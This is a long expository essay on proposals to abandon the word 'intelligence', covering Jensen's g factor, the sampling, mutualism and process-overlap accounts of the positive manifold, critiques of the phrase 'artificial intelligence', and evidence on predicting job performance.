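# Proposals to drop the word "intelligence" and name specific capabilities instead

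## What it means to drop the word "intelligence"

"Intelligence" is the ordinary English word for mental ability in general, and since the 1950s it has also been part of the name of a technology, artificial intelligence (AI). Some psychologists think their science would be better off without the word. Some scholars and campaign groups no longer say "artificial intelligence", and other people want to describe AI systems by what each of them can do. Such a position is called eliminativism about a word, the view that speakers should drop a term from some kind of discourse and not merely redefine it. An eliminativist then has to propose a replacement vocabulary, and much of the argument is over whether it can serve the old term's purposes.

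### What people want to drop

"Intelligence" is primarily the name of a human trait, the one most people think IQ tests measure. In *The g Factor* (1998), Arthur Jensen argued that psychologists should stop using the word for differences between people, because decades of attempts had produced no agreed definition. He still accepted it in everyday speech and in comparisons between species.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" names a technology and draws a different complaint. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that people now use the phrase as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it does not. She traces it to a grant proposal that John McCarthy wrote with three colleagues for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law stopped using the phrase in March 2022, and its director, Emily Tucker,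 explained the decision in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022). In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), written for two American advocacy groups, Williams and Winters ask policymakers for accurate definitions of particular kinds of system.

"AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for AI that matches people across most mental work. Companies announce it as a goal, and forecasters predict when it will arrive. Without the term, a company would have to say what work it wants its systems to do, and a forecaster would have to say which tasks AI will do, to what standard and by when.

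A person can reject one of these uses without rejecting the others. For example, a psychologist can believe that human test scores share a strong general component and still think "artificial intelligence" is a silly name for face-matching software. A campaigner against the phrase "artificial intelligence" may have no view about IQ.

### What would stand in its place

One kind of replacement is a technical construct, a quantity that researchers define by a calculation. The leading example is g, the general factor, which statistically summarizes what scores on many mental tests have in common. Jensen insisted that he was not offering g as a new synonym for "intelligence". Anyone who applies the same method to the same test data gets the same value for g, but that value has no meaning apart from the tests and the people who took them.

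Other proposals replace the word with a list of abilities. For people, the list might include specific abilities, meaning narrower skills that psychologists measure apart from g, such as verbal comprehension and processing speed. For machines, it contains capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do under stated test conditions. A list is more informative than a single word, but somebody has to decide where it stops. Jensen thought the number of mental abilities was unlimited and relied on statistics to group them.

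A third option, from the debate about technology, is to describe a system and its makers plainly. Tucker's example is a sentence saying that American states use AI to verify the identities of people who apply for unemployment benefits. In the rewritten version, the states contract with the company ID.me, which uses Amazon Rekognition, a face-matching algorithm. The new sentence includes two company names and a method, so a reader knows whom to ask about mistakes. Sentences like this are little help to someone who wants to compare a thousand schoolchildren or forty AI models, because they contain no estimate of ability.

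### Dropping a word, dropping a concept, redefining a term

These are separate operations, and people who argue about "intelligence" sometimes slide between them.

A speaker can drop a word and keep the concept. According to an article on the philosophy site IAI, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested replacing "AI" with "applied statistics". Anyone who does this is still talking about the same programs, under a plainer name.

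Dropping a concept is more drastic. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from things as they burned. When they came to explain burning by oxygen, they stopped believing in phlogiston rather than renaming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* distinguishes cases like this, where the thing turns out not to exist (its examples are demons and crystal spheres), from cases where the old term referred to something real that another vocabulary describes more accurately. Jensen compared "intelligence" to phlogiston, but the comparison fits his own position poorly, because he thought the differences between people's mental performances were real and that psychologists needed a more exact way to talk about them.

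Redefining a word keeps it in use but changes what it covers. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, though Pluto itself had not changed.

The obvious alternative to dropping a term is redefining it, and philosophers have begun to ask when each is justified. Kazankov's doctoral thesis, *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts* (2025), discusses "fake news", which the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote wanted academics and journalists to stop using, partly because people used it in so many ways that it had no settled reference. Kazankov replies that if careful speakers give it up, demagogues may find it easier to exploit, since nobody will be left using it properly. To prevent that, careful speakers would have to persuade the public to drop it too, which could be just as hard as persuading them to accept one definition. He concludes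 that anyone who recommends abandoning a term must show either that this is easier and safer than repairing it, or that the best efforts at repair have already failed. Jensen's history of failed definitions is an attempt to show the latter. The worry about exploitation also applies to "artificial intelligence", because a research centre that stops using the phrase cannot stop companies from advertising with it.

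The scope of the ban also matters. Herman Cappelen, in *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), argues that we should give up "democracy" and "democratic" generally because more effective expressions are easily available. *Keep using "democracy" in political theory* (2025) examines that argument only as it applies to political theory. A word might deserve different treatment in a laboratory, a statute and a newspaper, and hardly anyone in the debate about "intelligence" wants to drop it from all three.

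### Correlation, the positive manifold and g

The technical replacement needs some statistics, though not much.

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that records how closely two sets of scores go together across a group of people. At +1, a person's score on one test exactly determines their score on the other, and higher scores go with higher scores. At 0 there is no such tendency, and below 0 people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. If two tests have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.5, the best guess for someone who scores ten points above average on one is that they will score five points above average on the other. Many people's scores will be far from that guess.

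In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a small table of correlations. He had the ranks of twenty-two high school boys in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and had also measured how well they could tell musical pitches apart. These six measures form fifteen pairs, and all fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83. Oddly, pitch discrimination correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music (0.40).

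People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Jensen concedes that twenty-two boys prove very little, but the pattern has held up in a century of much larger studies. He reports that psychologists tried many times to devise mental test items that do not correlate at all, and failed every time. He attributes the occasional zero or negative correlation to sampling error, since such results become rarer as samples get larger and include a wider range of ability.

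A common factor compresses such a table. It is a hypothetical variable, not directly observed, that several tests are supposed to share. A test's loading is the correlation between that test and the factor. If the tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings.

If four tests, say vocabulary, arithmetic, block puzzles and memory for digits, all correlate with one another at 0.5, a single factor can reproduce all six correlations. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the factor. Because the correlations are all equal, the tests can share one loading, which is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

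The square of a test's loading is the proportion of the test's variance, or the spread of scores around their average, that the factor accounts for. Here the square is 0.5, so the factor accounts for half of each test's variance. The other half is unique to that test and comes from any special skill it requires and from measurement error. The example is fairly realistic, since g typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test.

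Real correlations are unequal, and then the loadings are unequal too. Jensen works through three tests, X, Y and Z, where X and Y correlate at 0.63, X and Z at 0.45, and Y and Z at 0.35. To find the loading of X, multiply the two correlations that involve X, divide by the remaining one, and take the square root:

√(0.63 × 0.45 ÷ 0.35) = 0.9

The same procedure gives 0.7 for Y and 0.5 for Z, and multiplying these loadings in pairs returns the three original correlations exactly. But with correlations of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, the procedure gives X a loading of 1.20, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. X and Y must then share something that Z lacks. So a positive manifold does not guarantee that one factor will be enough, and modern analyses of large test batteries usually find several narrower factors with g above them.

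This arithmetic summarises the correlations but does not show what causes them. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, imagined a mind made up of many small, independent units, with each test drawing on some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 units, equally important and varying independently from person to person, and each of the four tests draws on 500 at random. Any two tests will share about 250 units, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The table is the same as before and the loadings are still 0.71, but no single general ability produces them.

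Jensen accepted that factor analysis can identify a factor but cannot show what is responsible for it. Yet in a 1999 summary of his book for the journal Psycoloquy, he described g as a property of the brain that causes the positive correlations. That is a biological hypothesis, and support for it has to come from biology and from measurements such as reaction time.

The factor g describes differences among people in a group. Psychologists compute it from correlations between test scores across many people, so it can't be computed from a single test-taker. A person can rank high or low on g relative to others, but it makes no sense to say that g makes up some share of that person's mind.

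### What the parties disagree about

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing whether a dispute is only about words by forbidding the disputed term and its undisputed synonyms, then looking for any disagreement that the two sides can still state. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find they have little left to argue about if they can't use the word "planet". The dispute over "intelligence" is different, because at least three disagreements remain without the word.

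Tucker and others believe that talk of artificial intelligence leads the public to defer to software and to misunderstand how it works. This is a factual claim, and researchers can test it by changing the name and seeing whether people's beliefs change. Chalmers allows that a dispute over a word can have serious practical consequences when the word has fixed associations, as "torture" and "terrorism" do. If "intelligence" also has fixed associations, the choice of name matters even between people who agree on every technical detail.

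The positive manifold, whatever its cause, is much of the evidence that human performance is general. AI systems need their own evidence, and for them "general" can mean two things, either of which could be true without the other. It can mean that a single system is general-purpose, performing many different tasks without engineers building it separately for each. It can also mean that there is a positive manifold among AI systems, so that those that score well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI) tend to score well on the rest.

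It is unclear whether people can reason about general systems without a general word. Many arguments concern systems that could do most of what people do, including work that nobody has thought to list. Chalmers admits an exception to his test. If a language had only one moral word, "good", then forbidding it would leave speakers unable to state their moral disagreements, even real ones. He thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only with especially basic concepts. Defenders of a general word would have to show that "intelligence" expresses such a concept, or that the longer substitutes leave out something the arguments need.

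## Jensen's proposal to replace "intelligence" with g

Arthur Jensen took his complaint about the word "intelligence" from Charles Spearman, who had made it about seventy years before Jensen published *The g Factor*. Spearman, whose 1904 correlations began the study of g, wrote in *The Abilities of Man* (1927) that "intelligence" had become "a word with so many meanings that finally it has none". He had already put the word in quotation marks in the title of *The Nature of "Intelligence"* (1923).

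### The complaint Jensen inherited

Spearman's evidence came largely from the people who wrote intelligence tests. Authorities were about evenly split on whether memory was part of intelligence. The American Army's tests left memory out, while those of the French psychologist Alfred Binet included it. Lewis Terman, a leading American tester, used memory tasks in his individual tests but not in his group tests. Spearman found similar disagreements about imagination, language, attention and even the control of movement.

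The obvious remedy was to define the word, but he thought most proposed definitions were only remarks about intelligence. A definition has to fix exactly what a word covers. Neurons help to coordinate the body's reactions, for example, but nobody could use that fact to decide whether a particular cell is a neuron. The most popular definition of intelligence at the time, conscious adaptation to new situations, had the same defect. Psychologists who took "adaptation" to mean survival and those who took it to mean the fulfilment of a purpose could both accept the formula.

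Terman reasonably answered that physicists had long measured electricity without knowing what it was, so psychologists didn't need to define intelligence before measuring it. Spearman replied that a physicist must at least know which of several galvanometers (instruments that detect current) is connected to the circuit. Testers could likewise do without a theory of intelligence, he argued, but they had to agree on which mental operations belonged to it.

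Jensen conceded that one old definition, the medieval philosophers' "thinking in abstract terms", was fairly clear. But he considered it a more serious problem that even if every psychologist accepted a clear definition, that would not show it described a single ability that one number could measure. Only correlations between tests could show that.

Jensen also supported his case with two surveys of expert opinion. For one, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked fourteen American psychologists in 1921 what they meant by intelligence, and Jensen counted fourteen definitions that scarcely resembled one another. Terman defined it as the power to think abstractly, and Edward Thorndike as the power to give good responses "from the point of view of truth or fact". Jensen found one point of implicit agreement, that intelligence involved higher mental processes and not sensation or perception.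 But Spearman quotes a psychologist named Haggerty, writing in the same journal that year, who included both sensation and perception.

In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked twenty-five psychologists to define intelligence and compared their answers with those given in 1921. The 1986 group wrote more about how people process information and less about testing and education, but Sternberg and Detterman concluded that "substantial disagreement on a single definition still abounds". To Jensen, the experts seemed to agree mostly on the less important points.

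The surveys are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because fourteen people describing a thing in their own words will produce fourteen descriptions, some of which may be compatible. Spearman's observation about the tests is harder to dismiss, because anyone can check whether a test includes memory tasks.

### Jensen's argument

Jensen pointed out that psychologists use "intelligence" in several incompatible senses. Some mean the sum of all mental abilities, which nobody could ever list. Others mean g, and their colleagues complain that this leaves out every other ability. Some mean whatever abilities a particular culture values, and a few include motives and personality traits that help people succeed. Someone with a high g and no ambition would be intelligent in the second sense but not in the last.

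No experiment could show which sense of "intelligence" is correct. Jensen regarded formal definitions as conventions that scientists adopt to get on with their work, and he saw no point in quarrelling over them. But he refused to simply choose one definition of "intelligence" and stick to it, because he thought the word had picked up so many value judgments and prejudices outside science that it was useless in scientific discussion. His case for dropping the word rather than redefining it therefore depends on the claim that readers cannot set the ordinary meaning aside when a psychologist asks them to. The record of failed definitions supports that claim only indirectly, since it shows that experts disagreed, not that readers would have ignored a definition the experts had settled on.

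Jensen's alternative starts with the "item performance", his term for any voluntary act that other people can observe or a device can record, such as answering "four" to a sum, playing middle C or parking a car. Reflexes and accidents do not count. An item performance qualifies as an ability if it meets three conditions. The person must be able to repeat it more often than chance would allow, which rules out holding a winning lottery ticket. Observers must be able to score it against an objective standard, and it must have some generality.

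Jensen writes that researchers typically obtain three layers of factors from the correlations among many such abilities: a large number of narrow factors, six to eight broader ones above them, and g at the top. They can do this without deciding what intelligence is.

Jensen separated g even further from the everyday idea of intelligence in the abstract of his 1999 summary for Psycoloquy, where he wrote that g is not itself a cognitive ability and that no list of the knowledge, skills or mental processes that tests call on would describe it. This is why "g" cannot simply replace "intelligence" in a sentence. For example, it makes no sense to say that people use their g to solve a puzzle.

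### Where he kept the word

Jensen kept the word "intelligence" for comparisons between species. He used it to mean the processes of the nervous system that let an organism adapt to its surroundings, including perception, learning, memory and problem solving. All biologically normal members of a species have these processes, so in his usage they all have the same intelligence. It therefore makes sense to say that humans are more intelligent than dogs, but not that one person is more intelligent than another if neither has brain damage.

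Jensen explained the distinction between intelligence and g again after the psychologist Joseph Buckhalt reviewed the book approvingly in *Defending the Science of Mental Ability and Its Central Dogma* (1999). In *Reply to Buckhalt on Jensen on Intelligence-g-Factor* (1999), Jensen wrote that scientists could, in principle, learn everything there is to know about intelligence from one person. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German pioneer of memory research, discovered laws of learning and forgetting with himself as the only subject, but g cannot be found by studying one person. Intelligence and g also need separate explanations, because an account of how human memory works may not explain why one person's memory is better than another's.

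### The dispute with Humphreys

Lloyd Humphreys, an American psychologist who also studied the structure of test scores, preferred to keep the word "intelligence" and redefine it. He used it to mean the whole repertoire of knowledge and skills that a person has acquired by a given time and that psychologists agree to call intellectual. On this view, an intelligence test samples what someone has learned, much as a spelling test samples the words they can spell.

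In *Intelligence*, a volume in Humphreys's honour, Robert Linn (1989) observed that intelligence is both a scientific and a folk concept, and that the folk concept includes the idea of something inherited and unchangeable. An attraction of the repertoire definition is that it avoids this implication, since people add to a repertoire whenever they learn.

Jensen and Humphreys argued about the definition in print in 1994, and Jensen called the repertoire an epiphenomenon, or by-product, of g. In *The g Factor*, Jensen also objected that the definition requires psychologists to agree on which skills are intellectual, when their failure to agree was the original problem.

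The book also contains evidence that bears on the dispute, though Jensen directs it at anyone who explains differences in ability by past learning alone. Most adults can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. In some experiments people practised daily for months, and a few reached seventy or more. Their scores on IQ tests without a digit task did not improve, and they could still repeat only about seven letters.

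This is good evidence that practice on one task can leave a person's other abilities unchanged. It is weaker evidence against Humphreys's view, because the repertoire he describes includes everything a person has learned since birth, and a few months of practice with digits would add very little to it.

Jensen and Humphreys disagreed about whether to keep the word "intelligence", but hardly about the data. Humphreys also accepted a hierarchy of factors with a general one at the top, and he attributed their remaining differences mainly to philosophical outlook.

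### What g gains and what it gives up

The main advantage of Jensen's proposal is that other people can repeat the procedure. Jensen asks for at least nine tests, varied enough to produce at least three narrower factors, with no one kind of test dominating. If a researcher used ten tests of number skills, two of verbal reasoning and one of spatial reasoning, the general factor would include a large component of numerical ability. With a suitable set, the researcher can estimate a person's standing on g by averaging their standardised scores, giving more weight to tests with higher g loadings. Two laboratories that get different results can compare their tests and samples, which puts them in a better position than two psychologists who disagree about what "intelligence" means.

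g varies somewhat with the tests used. Jensen quotes the psychologist John B. Carroll, who said that g is "colored" or "flavored" by its ingredients, but Jensen reports that it stays much the same across many different collections of tests.

g also depends on who takes the tests. Factor analysis can detect only differences between people. Jensen illustrates this with the body measurements of Miss Universe contestants, who are so alike that an analysis would find fewer and much smaller factors than it would among people chosen at random. For the same reason, g accounts for less of the variation among students at highly selective universities, which choose them partly by tests that depend heavily on g. A population of identical people would have no g, even if they could all do calculus.

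People could apply the word "intelligence" to a single patient or machine, but they cannot do this with g, which requires a group. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, extend the statistical idea to computers by describing AGI in terms of the variance shared across artificial systems' performances, which also requires a group. The sense of "intelligence" that Jensen retained does not cover machines, because he defined it by the workings of a nervous system.

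### Whether g is the old word under a letter

Jensen wanted to drop the concept of intelligence, but his account of how to find g seems to use it to choose the tests. Researchers have to start with a varied set of mental tests, so they need some idea of what makes a test mental. In the reply to Buckhalt, Jensen says that a g factor will appear in any battery that is large and varied enough, provided the items call on the functions he had just listed as intelligence.

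Jensen has a fair defence. The list contains functions such as learning and reasoning, and he had openly kept the word "intelligence" in that sense. The list also does not need exact boundaries. If g comes out nearly the same with or without the memory tests, psychologists can disagree about whether memory belongs and still measure nearly the same thing. This largely solves Spearman's galvanometer problem, which the verbal definitions had left open.

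Jensen's use of g for both a statistical factor and a cause is harder to defend. Spearman had complained that "intelligence" was a hypostatized word, meaning that people assume it names a real thing because the word exists. A critic can say the same about g when the 1999 abstract in Psycoloquy describes it as a property of the brain that produces the correlations. Jensen also considered that property highly heritable, which brings back part of the popular idea that Linn described.

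Jensen denied that g has any "essence". He regarded each g that researchers obtain as an estimate of a true value, as with any other measurement. To look for causes, he compared the g loadings of the tests in a battery with how strongly each test correlated with something outside the battery, such as a measurement of the brain. If the tests with high loadings also had the high outside correlations, he took this as a clue that g was involved. The results did not always favor g. Inspection time, the exposure a person needs to see which of two lines is longer, was more closely related to a narrower factor of perceptual speed.

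A hypothesis that can fail in this way is more than a word mistaken for a thing. But Jensen said that such correlations only show where to look for a cause, and in an analysis of a dozen tests, each correlation rests on only a dozen pairs of numbers. The objection therefore has force when g names something in the brain, but very little when it names a factor. Writers could avoid most of the trouble by using g only for the factor and giving any proposed cause its own name.

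### Race and heredity

Jensen is best known for disputed claims about race and heredity. In a 1969 article he argued that differences in IQ between individuals are largely genetic, and that researchers should consider genetic as well as environmental causes for the average difference between black and white Americans. Jensen recalls in the preface to *The g Factor* that by 1973 he had concluded that both kinds of cause contributed to the racial difference, in about the same proportions as they do to differences within each group. This inference is not secure, because a trait can be highly heritable within two groups while the difference between them comes entirely from their environments.

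The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, one of Jensen's critics, reviewed his book on test bias in The New York Review of Books and argued that Jensen had cleared the tests of bias only in the statistician's sense. Most people who call the tests biased mean that black Americans score lower because of a deprived environment and not because of inherent ability, and Jensen's statistics did not address that charge. The word "bias" was thus causing the kind of confusion that Jensen later blamed on the word "intelligence".

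Jensen's proposal about terms can be accepted or rejected independently of his claims about race. By his definition, all normal human beings have the same intelligence, so all racial groups do too. He states his claim about average differences between groups in terms of g instead, and the evidence for and against it stays the same. A psychologist can use g without accepting Jensen's beliefs about race, and people who share those beliefs can keep using the word "intelligence".

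### Did psychologists drop the word?

Many researchers accepted g but did not follow Jensen in dropping the word "intelligence". Anderson (2000), in *An unassailable defense of g but a siren-song for theories of intelligence*, thought Jensen had made a compelling case that g was real, but called dropping the word a serious mistake. Linda Gottfredson reported in *The General Intelligence Factor* (1998) that most experts now used g as their working definition of intelligence. Jensen had refused to redefine the word this way.

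The word "intelligence" has also survived in the names of journals. The journal *Intelligence* published *Jensen on "Jensenism"*, Jensen's survey of his own career, in 1998, and Gignac and Szodorai's new attempt to define intelligence in 2024. The first issue of *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities*, published in 2025, included *A Gaggle of g's*, an article about Spearman's long argument with Godfrey Thomson.

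Jensen did not avoid the word entirely. "Intelligence" is among the keywords of his 1999 summary in Psycoloquy. In his reply to Buckhalt, he explained that intelligence is what all normal people have in common, then wrote of "individual differences in intelligence" one paragraph later.

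## Psychologists who would speak of separate abilities

Jensen wanted g to replace "intelligence" in science. Other psychologists object that g explains good performance no better than the old word did, and would rather talk about the separate abilities and processes people use when they take a test.

The British cognitive psychologist Michael Howe made the case against the word in "Does intelligence exist?", a November 1990 article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Howe accepted "intelligent" as a description of how well someone performs, but he objected to using intelligence to explain the performance. If a teacher calls a girl intelligent because she solves puzzles quickly, and then says she is quick because she is intelligent, the teacher has only repeated the observation. Similarly, a productive factory makes a lot of goods for its size, but anyone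 who wants to know why has to look at its machines, staff and suppliers.

Such words explain a little. When a glass breaks at a light tap, calling it fragile places the cause in the glass rather than in the force of the tap. If the girl also does well on unfamiliar tasks, calling her intelligent rules out the possibility that she had only practised these puzzles. But it doesn't explain what she does differently from other children, or whether the same thing is responsible for her success at every task. Three accounts of the positive manifold suggest that there may be no single cause.

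### Thomson's sampling model

The oldest of these accounts is Godfrey Thomson's, in which the mind is made up of many small, independent units that he called bonds. He left open what bonds were, and allowed that they could include inherited genes, acquired information and habits of thought.

When each test draws at random on half the bonds, any two tests correlate at about 0.5. If every bond has a variance of 1 and a score is the sum of its bonds, a test that draws on 500 of 1,000 bonds has a variance of 500. Two such tests share about 250 bonds, so their covariance is about 250 and their correlation is about 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5.

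Tests can also draw on different proportions of the pool. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions for two tests, their expected correlation is

r = √(p₁ × p₂)

Jensen's tests had correlations of 0.63 (X and Y), 0.45 (X and Z) and 0.35 (Y and Z), which a single factor reproduced with loadings of 0.9 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.5 for Z. Thomson's model reproduces them too if X draws on 81 percent of the bonds, Y on 49 percent and Z on 25 percent. For X and Y, √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.63. These proportions are the squares of the loadings, so whenever one general factor fits a table of positive correlations, some version of Thomson's model fits it equally well. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compares modern versions of the two models and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

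Critics of Thomson's model therefore needed evidence other than the correlations. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, though a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to require mostly the same mental processes, yet scores on the two correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes removes one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to widely shared bonds should weaken every ability a little. The evidence from brain damage is the strongest of the three, because the other two objections depend on guessing how much of the mind a test uses, and Thomson never supplied a way to measure that. Jensen himself thought the model was too vague to refute directly.

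In *A Gaggle of g's*, Gavan Tredoux makes a different complaint, that Thomson has cut g up without getting rid of it, because any bond can contribute to any test and each bond is therefore a small piece of general ability. Tredoux adds that people can't solve a complex problem just by applying more bonds, since they also have to do the steps in the right order. The second complaint is fair, and Thomson had no answer to it. The first matters less for the choice of words. In Thomson's model, two people can have the same total with almost no strong bonds in common, so a researcher looking for one property shared by all high scorers would not find it.

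In 1950 Thomson wrote that the disagreement between the two sides would disappear if everyone admitted that factors were only statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than "an index of the cost of living". He even allowed that g might come to have a kind of reality by being useful and influential in people's lives. He dropped these concessions from the next edition of his book a year later.

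### Mutualism

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, published in 2006 by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another to grow. A child with a better short-term memory, for instance, can work out better strategies, which then let the child use memory more efficiently. The paper called this mutualism, a term from ecology. It differs from Thomson's theory, in which the bonds do not affect one another. Biologists who found that lakes with cleaner water also had more kinds of plants and fish might conclude that the water and the wildlife supported each other, without having to suppose that each lake had a certain amount of general lake quality.

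In the model, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and the other abilities push it further. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + M × (the sum of all the other abilities)

where xᵢ is the final level of an ability, Kᵢ is the level it would have reached alone, and M is the strength of the help. The main simulation has sixteen abilities with limits that average 3, and M is 0.05. For a person with average limits, x = 3 + 0.05 × 15x, which gives x = 12. Each ability ends up four times as high as it would have without help.

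Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and drew each person's sixteen limits independently, so a high limit for memory did not make a high limit for language more likely. When M, the strength of the abilities' effects on each other's growth, was zero, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When M was 0.05, they were about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. The researchers then set M back to zero and gave people correlated limits, which is a simple way to build in a general factor, g. The correlations were again about 0.5.

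The equation shows how independent limits can produce correlated abilities. With these settings, raising one limit by a point raises the corresponding ability by about 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19. One person may therefore score well on everything because of an exceptional memory, and another because of an exceptional gift for language. The average correlation stayed roughly the same when the researchers let the strength of the help vary so that up to about a fifth of the links were harmful.

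Mutualism also accounts for why test scores from early childhood predict later scores poorly, a pattern that theories of g had mostly ignored. In 1949 the psychologist Nancy Bayley reported that children's scores in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their scores at eighteen, while scores from later childhood predicted adult scores well. Early scores also predict final ones poorly in the simulations, because the abilities have not yet had time to influence one another. A defender of g could reply that tests for babies measure different things from tests for teenagers.

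All this shows only that mutualism could produce the positive manifold. Van der Maas and colleagues did not fit the model to real test scores. Better evidence would come from improving one ability and checking whether the others improve too. The people who trained themselves to repeat seventy digits could still repeat only about seven letters, which counts somewhat against mutualism, though the model concerns development in childhood rather than a few months of drill.

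### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway (2019) return to Thomson's idea that tests overlap, and propose that they overlap in the executive processes people use to concentrate, keep a goal in mind and ignore distractions. The evidence comes from research on memory. In a simple span test, people memorise a list of words. In a reading span test, they read sentences and have to remember the last word of each. Both tests require storage, but the reading span test also requires control of attention, and it better predicts how well people reason about unfamiliar problems.

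According to Kovacs and Conway, executive processes act as a bottleneck. Someone who forgets the rule halfway through a problem will fail a word puzzle despite a large vocabulary, and will fail a shape puzzle despite a good eye for shapes. Weak executive processes lower scores on very different tests, which makes the scores correlate. If a person's executive processes are good enough for the task, the result depends on vocabulary or spatial skill, and those can differ widely.

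This would explain why correlations between tests are lower among people with higher overall ability (ability differentiation), and why people's worst performances on a task predict g better than their best ones. An ordinary model with one general factor predicts neither finding, because g has the same effect on a test score at every level of ability. Thomson's model has no bottleneck either, because its bonds add up.

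Kovacs and Conway also predicted that, if executive processes cause ability differentiation, it would be stronger in tests of working memory, which demand control of attention, than in tests of simple storage. In 2019, they and a colleague reported that it was.

A sceptic will say that the processes involved in nearly every test are a general ability under a new name. Kovacs and Conway answer that there are several such processes and that no single one has to take part in every test. They concede that psychologists still define these processes only in broad terms. Until researchers can name the processes and measure them separately, it will be hard to test this theory against a theory of g.

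### What follows for the vocabulary

Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from things like income and education. Income is part of what socioeconomic status consists of, so nobody has a high income because of their high status. If g is like this, it is a mistake to say "he solved it because of his high g", though "his IQ is 120" is still a good summary of test results. Jensen had called g a source of differences in performance, and Kovacs and Conway rewrite his sentence so that g becomes a result.

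They want psychologists to stop using "general intelligence" as the name of a mental ability, but they don't ask anyone to stop saying "IQ". They even endorse the old definition of intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure. Their proposal restricts the word "intelligence" less than Jensen's does, but goes further in rejecting the idea behind it.

None of the three accounts proves that there is no general ability. They show that the positive manifold is not enough to establish one.

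They also do not automatically favor the vocabulary of separate abilities. Psychologists find verbal and spatial ability by the same kind of factor analysis that yields g, and Howe's complaint applies to them as well, since "she has a large vocabulary because of her verbal ability" is no better than the teacher's remark about the puzzles. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues sorted the sixteen abilities into four groups, with strong help within each group (0.08) and weak help between groups (0.02). Factor analysis then found four group factors with a general one above them, although the researchers had given no group a common cause. Kovacs and Conway believe that broad abilities such as verbal ability do have a causal role. They may be right, but correlations between tests will not show this, and they need the kind of evidence they have for executive processes.

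### Predicting work and grades

A summary can be useful even if it isn't a cause, so psychologists also argue about which scores predict how well people do at work and in education. They call the correlation between a test score and a later outcome the test's validity.

The best-known result in favor of g comes from the US military, which gives applicants a set of tests called the ASVAB. Ree, Earles and Teachout (1994), in *Predicting Job Performance*, studied 1,036 Air Force enlistees in seven jobs and measured how well they carried out samples of their work. g was the best predictor, and adding specific abilities raised the correlation by only about 0.02 on average. The paper's subtitle, "Not much more than g", became well known. *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* (2017) attributes a premature decline in work on specific abilities to this line of research.

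Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, argue that the military studies were almost bound to get the results they did, because the ASVAB mostly tests verbal, mathematical and technical knowledge. In one analysis, all but two of its subtests had loadings above 0.79 on the general factor. Such subtests measure little beyond g. Nye and colleagues therefore combined results from many studies, including 636 correlations between specific abilities and performance, and looked at abilities less closely tied to g, such as processing speed.

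In their analysis, g alone accounted for 4 percent of the variation in how well people did their main tasks, and g together with six specific abilities accounted for 20 percent. The figures were 12 and 45 percent for performance in training, and 1 and 10 percent for helpful behavior beyond job duties.

These are big increases, and I doubt they can be taken at face value.

The weight for g became strongly negative (−0.77 for main tasks), which would mean that, among people with equal specific abilities, those with higher general ability did worse work. Predictors that overlap heavily often produce weights like this, and g correlated at 0.85 with quantitative knowledge. When Nye and colleagues used a method designed for overlapping predictors, the weight for g went to about zero, while knowledge of specialized subjects and processing speed still helped predict performance. The direction of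 the result is more believable than its size, because of this overlap and because the correlations had to be combined from different studies, as no single group of workers had taken all the tests.

If specific abilities matter because particular jobs require them, they should predict performance best in those jobs. Nye and colleagues found that matching the ability to the job made practically no difference, but a 2024 study by another group reported that specific abilities added more to prediction when they matched the outcome.

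Meanwhile, estimates of how well general ability predicts job performance have fallen. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired, who usually differ less in ability than the applicants did. This shrinks the correlation, so researchers correct for it. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the corrected validity of general ability at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that such corrections had often been too large, and estimated the validity at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives 0.22 for data from this century. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in performance that general ability accounts for, which drops from 26 percent to 10 and then to 5. Critics reply that many employers did hire partly on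 ability, so leaving out the correction makes the test look worse than it is.

A lower validity estimate for g does not by itself support specific abilities, since any error in the corrections could have inflated their validities too. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* reports that in the 2022 estimates, tests of job knowledge, such as questions about wiring for an electrician, predicted performance better than general ability did, with a validity of 0.40. Samples of the work itself did slightly better than general ability, at 0.33.

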